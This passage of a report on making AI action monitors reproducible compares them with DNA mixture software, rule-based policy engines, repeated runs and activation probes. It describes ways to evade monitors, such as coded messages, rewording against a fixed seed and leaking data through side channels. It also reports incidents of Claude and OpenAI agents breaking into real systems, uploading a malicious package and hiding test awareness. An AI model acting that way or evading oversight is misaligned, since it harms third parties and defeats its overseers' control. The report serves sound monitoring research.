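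STRmix, a program developed in New Zealand and Australia, works out how well different combinations of genotypes explain the peaks. There are too many possibilities to check them all, because the program also has to consider how much DNA each person left and how badly it has degraded. It therefore uses a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. The program starts from a random guess about the genotypes and the amounts of DNA.
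2. It proposes a small random change and calculates how well the new guess would explain the peaks.
3. If the new guess is better, the program accepts it. If it is worse, the program accepts it only some of the time, and less often the worse it is.
4. After many thousands of such steps, the share of time the program has spent on each combination of genotypes becomes that combination's weight.

The weights go into a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if an unknown person did. In the simplest case, with one unidentified contributor and one locus, the ratio is

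LR = wₛ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

Here wₛ is the weight of the suspect's genotype, and each possible genotype i has a weight wᵢ and a frequency pᵢ in the population. Suppose only two genotypes are possible, each with a weight of 0.50. The suspect's occurs in 1% of people and the other in 4%. The ratio is 0.50 / (0.005 + 0.020) = 20. If another run takes a slightly different random path and gives the suspect's genotype a weight of 0.52 and the other 0.48, the ratio becomes 0.52 / (0.0052 + 0.0192), or about 21.3.

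The program multiplies the ratios for the separate loci. If all 20 rose by the same 6.6%, the final figure would be about 3.6 times as high. In practice, some ratios rise while others fall, so much of the variation cancels out.

### How laboratories check the spread

Laboratories validate such a program by measuring how much its answers vary, because they can't demand an exact match. In guidelines published in 2015, SWGDAM, a working group of North American forensic scientists, tells laboratories to analyse the same input repeatedly and examine the variation in the likelihood ratios. Laboratories also test the program on mixtures from known people, including comparisons with people who did not contribute. These tests can reveal a program that repeatedly gives the wrong answer.

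Within each run, STRmix also follows several random paths at once and checks whether they agree. If they differ too much, the analyst can run the program for longer. Laboratories also commonly give the defendant some benefit of the doubt by reporting a figure from the low end of the range of plausible ratios. This accounts for random variation in the calculation and uncertainty about how common the genotypes are.

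An analyst can also fix the seed, so that a rerun with the same input, version and settings should give the same result. In a study published in 2024, the US standards institute NIST, the FBI and the New Zealand institute that helped develop STRmix analysed the same files with different seeds on different computers. They found that the variation in the results came from the random sampling, and that changing the computer did not add to it. The output of a language model monitor is harder to reproduce, because a change of hardware can alter it even with a fixed seed.

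As with a monitor's verdict, the defence can check the reported number by using the original seed, but it needs to try other seeds to find out whether that number was unusually high. The laboratory should also decide in advance which run it will report, because reproducibility alone doesn't stop an analyst from trying many seeds and choosing the figure that best suits the prosecution.

### What courts have decided

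The main court disputes have been about validation and access, not small differences between runs. In *People v. Hillary* (2016), a New York murder case, the judge excluded STRmix results because the state police laboratory that produced the DNA data had not validated the program for its own use. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the evidence was a mixture of three people's DNA on a gun. STRmix calculated that the mixture was 49 million times as likely if the defendant had contributed to it as if he had not, although he would have contributed only about 7% of the DNA. A trial judge excluded the result as unreliable, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision, relying partly on published tests of the program and the Michigan laboratory's own validation.

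Courts have disagreed about how far the defence may examine the software. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence the source code of TrueAllele, a rival program that also samples at random, under conditions that kept the code confidential. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction based partly on TrueAllele even though the defence had not received the code. Both disputes, like the Houston teachers' case, were over who could check the calculation.

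There are good reasons to want that access. In 2015, the authorities in Queensland disclosed that a coding fault in STRmix had affected likelihood ratios in 60 cases. Repeating an affected run with the same seed and version would have produced the same faulty result.

DNA software shows that a legal system can accept decisions based on random sampling if someone has measured how much the results vary and tested the program on cases with known answers. An operator could do the same for a monitor by rerunning it with different seeds on emails whose correct treatment is already clear. But random variation matters less for most DNA results than for a monitor's borderline decisions. SWGDAM guidelines describe any ratio of at least one million as "very strong support", so the figure in the gun case could fall tenfold without changing its description. A ratio that varied between 9,500 and 10,500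 might be described to a jury as either "moderate" or "strong" support, depending on the seed.

The manager's email is closer to this borderline ratio. A monitor that blocks it on 55% of runs reports only "block" to her, without the percentage or a margin of error, and no expert witness has to explain the verdict under cross-examination.

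## Can fixed rules replace a model-based monitor?

A company that finds repeatable inference too expensive could replace the language model with a policy engine, which gives the same answer for the same facts and rules on any computer. An auditor can also read the rule that applied. A policy engine works well when the danger is visible in data a system already records, such as a file's label or a recipient's address, but badly when spotting the danger requires understanding a text.

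### How a policy engine decides

*VeriWeave Govern* describes one design in detail. A request to the engine lists who is acting, the operation, the resource, the purpose, the time, the context (such as the destination and how sensitive the data is) and any supporting evidence. Each rule has a condition and a verdict, and may also require certain types of evidence, such as an approved change ticket. The engine then works as follows:

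1. It finds every rule whose condition fits the request.
2. If any of these rules says "deny", it denies the action.
3. If none does, it sends the action to a person when a matching rule says "review", when required evidence is missing, or when no rule matches at all.
4. It allows the action only if none of this applies.

The order of the rules makes no difference, and adding an "allow" rule can never lift a denial. The rules count evidence by type, so ten policy documents can't replace one missing contract. An unfamiliar kind of action goes to a person, so it is neither allowed automatically nor blocked permanently.

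Even this engine has a trained part, a small statistical model that scores each piece of evidence on features such as its source, signature and age. The engine accepts evidence that scores at least 0.76. The model's weights are fixed, so the same document always gets the same score, but they come from training rather than from a written rule about which documents to trust.

### The customer file without its label

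Suppose the manager's company has three rules:

- Allow email to a registered supplier, with a current contract as required evidence.
- Review any email that takes an attachment outside the company.
- Deny any email that takes a file labelled as customer data outside the company.

Suppose also that somebody has corrected the supplier register, so the engine accepts the accountants' contract as evidence. The table shows three ways the agent might send the same information.

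| What the agent sends | Rules that match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet, labelled as customer data | Allow, review and deny | Deny |
| A copy of the spreadsheet with no label | Allow and review | Review |
| No attachment, only a chatty message | Allow | Allow |

The message in the last row begins, "The bakery on Mill Lane is about four thousand behind, and the dentist next door has paid up," and goes on to cover every customer in the spreadsheet. Any reader would notice that it describes customers' debts, but the engine receives only an ordinary email to a registered supplier, with no attachment and no label, so it allows the email and would allow it again on every rerun.

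The company could add a rule that searches emails for customers' names, but this message contains none. It could also search for street names and amounts, but the agent could avoid both by writing that "our oldest customer owes roughly a month's rent". Sending every long external email to review would catch the message, but reviewers would also have to read most of the company's normal correspondence.

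*AgentTrust* measured how far extra rules can close such gaps. Its developers wrote more rules for cloud systems and tested the rules on actions they had not used while writing them. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%. Accuracy rose from 40% to 70% for actions involving cloud permissions and secrets, which often contain a telltale command, but stayed at 29% for database actions and 50% for software packages. A language model got 86% for database actions and 80% for software packages.

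*AgentTrust* points out that an engineer and a thief might use the same command to read a stored password, so a rule that checks only the command's text cannot tell them apart. A language model that receives only the command cannot either. In such cases, a model can do better than a rule only with more context, such as what the user asked for. A rule could use that context too, if someone encoded the request as a field for it to check.

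### What the VeriWeave tests found

*VeriWeave Govern* tested its engine on 60,000 synthetic cases, generated in 30 batches of 2,000. The cases covered five areas, including healthcare and financial services, and some contained attacks such as forged signatures, outdated documents or large amounts of irrelevant evidence. The engine gave the correct verdict in 98.9% of cases and never returned "allow" when it should not have.

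The correct verdicts came from a program that followed the same principles as the engine, including its evidence requirements and its treatment of unknown actions. The test therefore shows that the engine carries out its own policy, even under attack, but not that the policy is good. The same problem affects the experiments in which the team removed one safeguard at a time. Without the evidence check, 28.7% of all cases became false allows, and without the rule that sends unknown actions to review, 12.8% did. Because the correct verdicts assume these safeguards, the results show that they matter a great deal in this benchmark, but not necessarily elsewhere.

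A second test compared human judgements with the verdicts of VeriWeave, the general-purpose policy engines Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar, and Google's language model Gemma 4 31B at temperature zero. The team wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, split evenly between public administration, company IT, and data and AI governance. Two people labelled them independently, without seeing any system's answers. They allowed 80 actions, denied 50 and sent 20 to review.

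| System | Agreement with the two people | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar (each) | 80% | 30 actions sent to review that the people allowed |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3% | One allowed action and three denied ones sent to review |

None of the four systems produced a false allow, but the test included only 70 cases that should have been denied or reviewed. A system that wrongly allowed 2% of such cases would still have about a 24% chance of making no such error in the test, so the result can't establish that either approach is safer.

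The rule engines' lower score probably reflects their policy more than the engines themselves, since all three ran versions of the same coarse policy. The team's provisional labels also differed from the human labels in 30 cases, and in all of them the team had chosen review while the people had chosen to allow the action. With more specific rules, the engines might have allowed many of those actions. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a similar rule system for AI agents, warns that executable rules don't prove that a policy is complete, and that a missing exception still produces a wrong decision.

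The two people agreed on all 150 cases and rated their confidence at 4.87 out of 5 on average. Their agreement suggests that the scenarios were clear, so Gemma's score is weak evidence of how well it would judge borderline cases like the manager's. The test also compared only one set of Gemma's answers with the labels, so it doesn't show how many would change on a rerun.

The engines sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions (37.5%) to a person for unnecessary review. *VeriWeave* warns that too many reviews of low-risk actions may lead staff to bypass the system or approve requests mechanically, as many users of Claude Code seem to do.

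### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Rules are clearly better than a language model at some parts of a decision. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to recommend share purchases, then used a fixed program to check whether a customer could sensibly carry them out. The broker in the study charges $2.50 for every started $1,000 of an order, so an order of a dollars costs

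fee = $2.50 × ⌈a / 1,000⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. One $900 order costs $2.50, but two $450 orders cost $5. The program rejects a recommendation that splits an order in a way that raises the fee. It also rejects orders under $250, because the fee would exceed 1% of the order, and recommendations that spend more cash than the customer has.

The researchers ran 24 difficult scenarios three times with each of three prompts. The table shows how often the recommendations passed every check.

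| What the prompt contained | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 60% | 53% |
| The task and the rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| The task with the fee arithmetic already done | 100% | 99% |

Giving the models the rules made almost no difference, but doing the arithmetic for them removed nearly all the failures. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness was computation. This fits GPT-5.5 well, whose errors with the basic prompt were 29 costly splits and 18 orders that were too small. Opus mostly failed by giving no amounts, which happened in 30 runs. It gave them once the arithmetic was done, so the calculation may have been the obstacle, but the experiment doesn't prove this.

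The checks covered only what a program can calculate or look up. They could not test whether a share suited the customer, so the study doesn't show that the models' judgement was sound. It does support Shergadwala's advice to use code for whatever code can verify. In the manager's case, code can count the customers in the spreadsheet, check whether the accountants' contract has expired and compare the address with the one in the contract. The model can then judge what the manager's request covered, without also having to get the dates right.

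### Two different limits

A monitor that only watches what an agent does cannot enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors that follow a single run of a program and stop it before a forbidden step can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. A run violates a safety property at a definite point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. "No file labelled as customer data leaves the company" is a safety property, but "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not, because the answer might still come however long a customer has waited.

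Complete secrecy isn't a safety property either. Suppose the agent writes "see you Thursday" to the accountants if the company's largest customer is behind on payments, and "see you Friday" if not. Anyone who knows the code learns whether the customer is behind. To detect this, a monitor would have to compare the email with what the agent would have written if the customer had paid, which a single run doesn't show. A language model used in place of the rules has the same limit. It might flag the sentence as odd, but it can't establish from one email that the day depends on the customer's payments.

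A company can instead enforce a stricter policy that is a safety property. Schneider's example is a monitor that starts in a state called "no file read" and switches to "file read" as soon as the program opens a file. From then on, it forbids sending any message. This would stop the coded email, but also every harmless email the agent tried to send after opening a file. The policy also works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending. Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For example, an agent might put a balance in a calendar invitation or a web search.

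The message about the bakery shows a different limit. Its text contains the customers' debts, so a monitor that understood the text could stop it from a single run. But no field records that the message contains debts, and nobody can list every wording that would convey them. The table separates the two limits.

| Policy | Can one run show a violation? | Can someone write it as a rule over recorded fields? |
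|---|---|---|
| No file labelled as customer data leaves the company | Yes | Yes |
| The agent sends nothing after opening the customer file | Yes | Yes, if the rule covers every way of sending |
| No email tells an outsider what a customer owes, in any wording | Yes | No, because somebody has to understand the text |
| Nothing in an email depends on what customers owe | No | Only as a stricter substitute, such as the second policy |

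Under Schneider's theory, a monitor can use any yes-or-no test that a computer can always complete. A language model with exactly repeatable inference could provide such a test, so his result doesn't favour written rules over models. The third policy therefore doesn't necessarily require a monitor whose verdicts vary.

### When a model fills in the facts

The company could deal with the bakery message by adding a field called "contains customer data" and having a language model fill it in. The rules would stay fixed, and the engine would still give the same answer for the same facts. But the facts could now vary between runs on the same email. If the model answered "yes" on 80% of runs, the engine would block the email on 80% of runs, just as if the model had given the verdict itself.

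The more facts a model extracts, the more likely a rerun is to differ. If a model fills in four fields and each stays the same on 98% of reruns, all four will match on only 92%, assuming they vary independently. Some of those differences won't affect the verdict, because no rule depends on them. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes variation between runs in a system that turns court judgments into structured records. Identical judgments still produced different results after its developers took several steps to standardise the output.

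Rerunning the engine on the stored facts will always reproduce the verdict, but this only confirms that the engine applied the rules to those facts. An auditor could mistake it for evidence that the whole decision is repeatable. To check the facts themselves, the auditor needs the original text and the model's raw answer, and has to run the model again.

Variation is easier to manage if the model does its work before any case arrives. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype for the Austrian bank Erste Bank, in which Claude Opus 4.8 extracts rules from the 90 paragraphs of a lending policy. Over five runs, it found 37 different rules. The 33 that appeared in every run included all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. Voboril kept the 36 rules that appeared at least three times. Staff can inspect and correct such a list once,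 and every loan application is then checked against the same rules.

In this prototype, a model also applies the rules to each application, so the verdicts could still vary. Voboril reran only the extraction. When the model checked 11 real applications, it found 11 of their 13 known policy exceptions and some problems that staff had missed, but it also raised false alarms.

### Rules, models and people in layers

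Many developers therefore combine the two approaches. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) argue in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that neither is enough alone, because fixed restrictions take too little account of context and can make an agent less useful, while hidden instructions can manipulate a model's judgement. They recommend using both, and asking a person to confirm critical or irreversible actions, such as large payments.

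In the manager's company, rules could block outgoing passwords and files labelled as customer data. A model could check everything else for disguised customer details, and a person could decide any cases that the rules or the model sent for review. The manager's email would still be blocked unless the company added an exception for accountants under contract, perhaps one that required evidence of a person's approval.

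The company also has to decide which layer can overrule another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns self-improving agents, lets a fixed check overrule a model's approval but never lets the model overrule the check's rejection. Persuasive text therefore can't bypass a hard limit by influencing the model, but the model also can't correct a rule that is too strict. The paper lists three failures of model judges for which it found no deterministic remedy, including a tendency to treat equivalent answers as different.

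A less strict arrangement would let the model release cases that the rules had sent to review, while denials stayed final. In the 150-case test, the engines sent 50 cases to review, of which the two people would have allowed 30. Gemma would have released at least 29 of those 30 and none of the 20 that needed a review. This would have saved a lot of work, but 20 cases are too few to rely on. A model that wrongly released one such case in ten would still have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

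Claude Code is a deployed example of layering. According to Anthropic, a fixed list lets through tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead without a model's approval, because developers can review them later. The model judges most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. If it keeps blocking the agent, a person takes over.

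Fixed "allow" rules can let dangerous commands bypass such a system. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules permitted any Python program, which can do almost anything. Claude Code ignores such broad rules when the model handles approvals, because they would let the most dangerous commands run without the model's review.

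Anthropic published error rates for an early version of the monitor, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company gave separate rates for the quick first stage and for the complete monitor, which adds the second stage of written reasoning.

| Type of error | First stage alone | Complete monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking harmless actions, in 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowing dangerous actions, in 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
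| Allowing data leaks, in 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Those cases are the most relevant to the manager, because the agent was trying to help and did more than the user authorised.

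Anthropic later worked with the safety company Apollo Research, which attacked the monitor with synthetic cases. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because the model now receives more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Software can look up many such facts exactly, so the improvement resembles the one in the investment study.

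Anthropic also added "hard denies", a category of actions that the monitor should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending a company's secrets outside. A model still has to decide whether an action falls into the category. It might classify the customer spreadsheet as secret on one run and as ordinary renewal figures on the next. A network setting that blocks the agent from contacting outside addresses doesn't depend on that judgement, but it would also block the emails the manager wants to send.

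### How much each layer adds

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured whether rules and models make different mistakes. Yang used 560 actions that a monitor should block and counted an action as caught if any layer stopped it or sent it to a person. The 174 rules in *AgentTrust* missed 13.4% of the actions, and each of two Claude models missed 10.5%. If errors were independent, the rules and one of the models would both miss about 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed seven (1.3%). The two models would both miss about 1.1%, but they both missed 29 (5.2%), nearly five times as many as predicted.

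Pairing a model with a set of rules may therefore work better than pairing it with a second model, even if the rules are less accurate. Yang found no clear benefit from choosing the second model from a different company, which fits the earlier finding that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. But the results did not establish that rules and models make independent errors, and nobody in the experiment was trying to evade both layers at once.

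The advantage also depends on whether the rules suit the task. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 actions from areas they had not been written for, such as cloud identity and software packages. On these actions, combining the rules with a model was no better than combining two models. Yang then added rules for cloud systems, which reduced the rule layer's overall miss rate by about a fifth. But the new rules caught nothing new when combined with three models, because the models had already caught almost every action that those rules stopped. A company deciding whether more rules are worth writing should test them together with its model, since their accuracy alone can be misleading.

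Human review helps only if someone is there to respond. GPT-5.5, another model in the study, sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to review. If a reviewer stops all 47, 1.4% of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 9.8% if none of the 47 are stopped.

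## Does requiring reproducibility limit what a monitor can detect?

Fixed rules let through the chatty message about the bakery's debts, so a company that wants to stop such messages needs a monitor that can understand text. If making the monitor's verdicts repeatable also made it miss more leaks, the auditor would benefit, but customers would be harmed when their balances leaked. Recording the seed doesn't make the monitor miss more, but slower computation can, and so can requiring that outsiders be able to rerun it.

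### Why recording the seed costs no accuracy

Let M(x, s) be the monitor's verdict on case x with seed s. On a server with exactly repeatable inference, the same case and seed always give the same verdict, so even a monitor that samples its words is a deterministic function of the two together. Suppose the company has N test cases and knows the correct verdict yᵢ for each. The monitor's accuracy with seed s is

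A(s) = (number of cases where M(xᵢ, s) = yᵢ) / N

If the company picks a seed at random, its expected accuracy is the mean of A(s) over all seeds. A mean can't be higher than every number it averages, so at least one seed is at least as accurate as the random monitor. If three seeds get 7, 8 and 9 emails out of ten right, the mean is 8, and the company could fix the second or third seed without losing accuracy on those emails.

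The company can keep drawing a new seed for every email and record each one, without having to find a good seed. Recording the seeds doesn't affect the verdicts, so the monitor catches exactly what it would have caught anyway, and the auditor can rerun every case.

Searching for the best seed can even be misleading. Suppose each verdict has an independent 90% chance of being right, and the company tries 100 seeds on 200 test emails. The best seed will probably score about 95% by luck, but it will get only 90% of new emails right.

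The argument also works only with a single measure of success. Suppose one seed catches 90% of dangerous emails and blocks 6% of harmless ones, while another catches 80% and blocks 2%. A random choice between them averages 85% and 4%, and neither seed does as well as that on both measures. The company has to decide how many harmless emails it would block to catch one more dangerous one before it can combine the two error rates into a single score. Some seed will then score at least as well as the average.

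The most important assumption is that the cases don't adapt to the monitor. An agent that knew the company's fixed seed could look for a wording that gets past the monitor with that seed, and the monitor's score on the old test emails would then be a poor measure of how well it was working.

### Several runs with recorded seeds

Randomness can help a monitor if the company runs it more than once and blocks the action when any run objects. Suppose a single run catches a certain kind of data leak with probability 0.3. Five independent runs all miss it with probability 0.7⁵, so the chance that at least one catches it is

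1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

A majority vote would do the opposite and catch the leak only 16% of the time, because most runs miss it.

False alarms rise as well. If one run wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, at least one of five runs will flag 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. Running the monitor once on each action would catch about three of the dangerous ones and raise 200 false alarms. Running it five times would catch about eight and raise 960. A person would then have to deal with 115 false alarms for each dangerous action caught, compared with 67 for a single run.

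As with a majority vote, an auditor can repeat all five runs if the seeds are recorded and inference is exactly repeatable. A company that instead tried to make the monitor repeatable by setting the temperature to zero would lose the gain from running it five times, because every run would give the same answer. For example, a monitor that answers in a single token and gives "block" a probability of 0.3 and "allow" 0.7 would answer "allow" every time.

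For a monitor like that, though, the company can catch the leak with less compute by reading the probability of "block" from one run and blocking anything that scores above, say, 0.2. This is deterministic and needs no sampling. Repeated runs are more useful for a monitor that reasons before it answers, since the probability of its final word can be misleading.

The 83% also depends on the runs being independent. A monitor that catches the same three leaks in every ten each time it runs also has a detection rate of 30%, but five runs would still catch only 30%. In the restaurant experiment described earlier, two Claude Opus models changed their decision in only about 1% of cases when rerun, so extra runs would have found very little more. A company should measure the gain on its own cases before paying for five runs.

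### What *Stochastic CHAOS* shows

A language model gives some probability to many different answers, and a single run at temperature zero shows only one of them. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, build a case against deterministic inference on this fact. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with probability q, at least one of k sampled answers will be harmful with probability

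1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each sampled answer has a q = 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of k = 16 independent samples is harmful is about 15%. But a safety test that checks only the temperature-zero answer will record no risk from the prompt if that answer is harmless.

Their first experiment used 17 models and four standard language tests, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They reworded the test items without changing the correct answers and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. One model, which they call only "Claude", kept 79% to 82% of its accuracy with a single answer at temperature zero, and 85% to 91% with a majority vote over ten sampled answers.

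A second experiment used two sets of maths problems and a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. It compared one answer at temperature zero with 16 sampled answers, and counted the 16 as a success if any was right.

| Model | One answer at temperature zero | At least one of 16 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62% | 73% |
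| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 64% | 72% |

These figures are weak evidence. Their table's caption calls the values "simulated", so they may not be measurements. They also don't fit well with the rest of the table. For DeepSeek's accuracy to rise from 67% to 82%, sampling would have to get right about 45% of the questions the single answer got wrong, but the table gives 31%. Averaging over three tests might explain part of the difference.

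The scoring also favours the 16 answers, because only one of them has to be right. Someone who tossed a coin 16 times for each yes-or-no question would almost always be right at least once. A user would benefit from the extra answers only if they could tell which one was correct. A monitor that blocks whenever any run flags a problem avoids that difficulty, but it raises more false alarms, which this scoring doesn't count.

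Even taken at face value, the experiments are evidence only against relying on a single run at temperature zero. Joshi and colleagues define the strictest kind of determinism as excluding sampling, and they equate temperature zero with the deterministic inference that batch-invariant kernels provide. But those kernels make a model's scores repeatable at any temperature. With seeded sampling, which SGLang offers, a company could repeat all 10 or all 16 answers exactly. Neither experiment included a seeded version, but there is no reason to expect that recording the seeds would have changed the results. Joshi and colleagues also call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

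They are right that one run can hide what a model usually does, as an Anthropic investigation shows. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In one incident, an internal research model realised its target was real and stopped the attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts. An exact replay with the original seed would have shown it stopping every time, making the model look much safer than it was.

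None of this shows whether exact inference itself makes a monitor better or worse at detecting problems. A direct test would run one monitor on the same labelled cases with ordinary and with batch-invariant kernels, at the same temperature, and compare the detection rates. There is little reason to expect a difference, because rounding errors don't tend to favour correct verdicts. In the caching experiment described earlier, there was no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

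### Fewer checks on the same hardware

Exact inference can still reduce detection because it takes more computing time. In the SGLang test by LMSYS, it took about 34% longer. A server that was already fully occupied would then complete 1/1.34, or roughly 74%, as many checks, so 10,000 an hour would fall to about 7,400. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of the dangerous actions it checks, and the company lets the other 2,600 actions through unchecked. If dangerous actions are just as common among those, the overall detection rate falls from 80% to about 60%.

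The loss depends heavily on the software. With Detent, the system that fixes the choice of kernels in advance, the same server would keep 85% to 96% of its coverage. With vLLM's built-in mode, it would keep less than 10% in the worst case vLLM's developers measured. A company that only needs to reproduce old verdicts can avoid nearly all of the loss by logging the batch size instead.

The company can also choose which checks to give up. Most of what an agent does is routine, and fixed rules can approve some of it without a model, as Claude Code's list of read-only tools does. If the company skips the model's checks on those actions, losing a quarter of the model's capacity matters much less than if it skipped actions at random.

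Running the monitor several times on one action leaves less capacity for checking others. Suppose the server can do 1,000 runs an hour, 1,000 actions arrive each hour, and a single run catches 30% of dangerous actions. Checking every action once catches 30% of the dangerous ones. Checking 200 randomly chosen actions five times each catches 83% of the dangerous actions among those 200, but only 17% of all dangerous actions. The company should therefore save the extra runs for actions that already look suspicious.

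### New versions and live investigations

To rerun the June verdict on the manager's email, the company has to keep the June monitor, but it can store that version for audits and switch to a better one the same day. Requiring replay therefore doesn't by itself hold back improvements.

A stricter reproducibility rule could limit what a monitor detects. If the company had to show that a new monitor gave the same verdicts as the old one, or had to wait for recertification after every change, it would keep running the weaker version in the meantime. For example, the improvement to Claude Code's monitor after Apollo Research's tests cut the share of attacks it missed by five percentage points. If agents made 1,000 such attacks a month, each month of delay would let 50 more through.

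The delay would be especially harmful for monitors that improve whenever the underlying model does. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations. After each response, a short instruction prompts Claude to state whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the model's cache. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These aren't true detection rates, since the stronger classifier makes mistakes too. But the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

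Every new Claude model therefore comes with a new monitor. Anthropic could replay an old assessment only if it kept the old model. For an exact match, it might also have to restore the cache to its original state.

A frozen monitor can also get worse as the agents it watches change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that relied on the agent's written reasoning might keep returning the same verdicts on last year's transcripts while missing more of what new agents do.

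Decisions are also hard to reproduce when a monitor has to look something up, because the answer may be gone by the time an auditor asks for a rerun. In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where most Python software is installed from, while insisting in its reasoning that the site was simulated. Fifteen systems installed the package. A monitor with access to the real PyPI could have found the package there, but an auditor who repeated the check months later probably couldn't, because PyPI removes malicious packages.

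Replaying stored lookups, as in cut-point replay, deals with most of this. A rule that allowed only verdicts an auditor could regenerate from the original email alone would be much more harmful. It would effectively ban live lookups, so the monitor would have to rely on the agent's claim about whether PyPI was real.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Some monitors examine the numbers inside the agent's model while it works, as well as or instead of what it writes. At each token, a layer of the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The simplest monitor of this kind is a probe, which multiplies each activation hⱼ by a learned weight wⱼ and adds up the results:

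score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The probe raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Developers find the weights wⱼ and the constant b by training on examples of good and bad behaviour. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Goodfire's researchers built probes that detect it in real time.

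Other tools translate the activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model being examined. The first learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activations from that description. Both are rewarded for accurate reconstruction, so the first learns to write descriptions that contain information about the activations. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being truthful or easy to understand, but tests showed that they became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

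According to Lindsey, such translation tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The Mythos 5 incident shows what they might add, because Anthropic found that its interpretability evidence "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state.

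A probe is as easy to replay as any other calculation if the auditor has the activations. Someone has to obtain them by running the agent's model on the same text, which requires the model's weights. A company with an open-weight agent can give an auditor everything needed, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released translators for several popular open models. For a closed model, usually only the developer can obtain the activations. If the law required that any outsider be able to rerun a monitor's verdicts, developers of closed models would have to publish their weights or give up this kind of monitoring.

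Even the developer can lose access to a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the independent evaluator METR as saying that its investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI's researchers no longer had access to it either. Henry also found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts.

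One way to let outsiders check such a monitor without giving them the weights is for the developer to store the activations along with the transcript. By the storage figures given earlier, one layer's activations for a 4,096-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 67 megabytes. An auditor could then recompute the probe's score, but couldn't tell whether the stored activations had come from that model.

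A cryptographic proof could establish that and also cover the probe's small extra calculation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. A newer product from Attestable may be far faster. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports the vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 GPU. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 19 seconds. In August 2026, however, outsiders could not rerun Attestable's tests, and they could not review the proof system's security because Attestable had not said which system it used.

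The developer could also let an auditor rerun the monitor inside the company. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees so that METR could investigate the four Claude incidents. A similar agreement could cover reruns of a probe. The auditor would still depend on the developer to supply the right model, but the developer could keep both its weights and its best monitor.

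### Searching old transcripts with newer monitors

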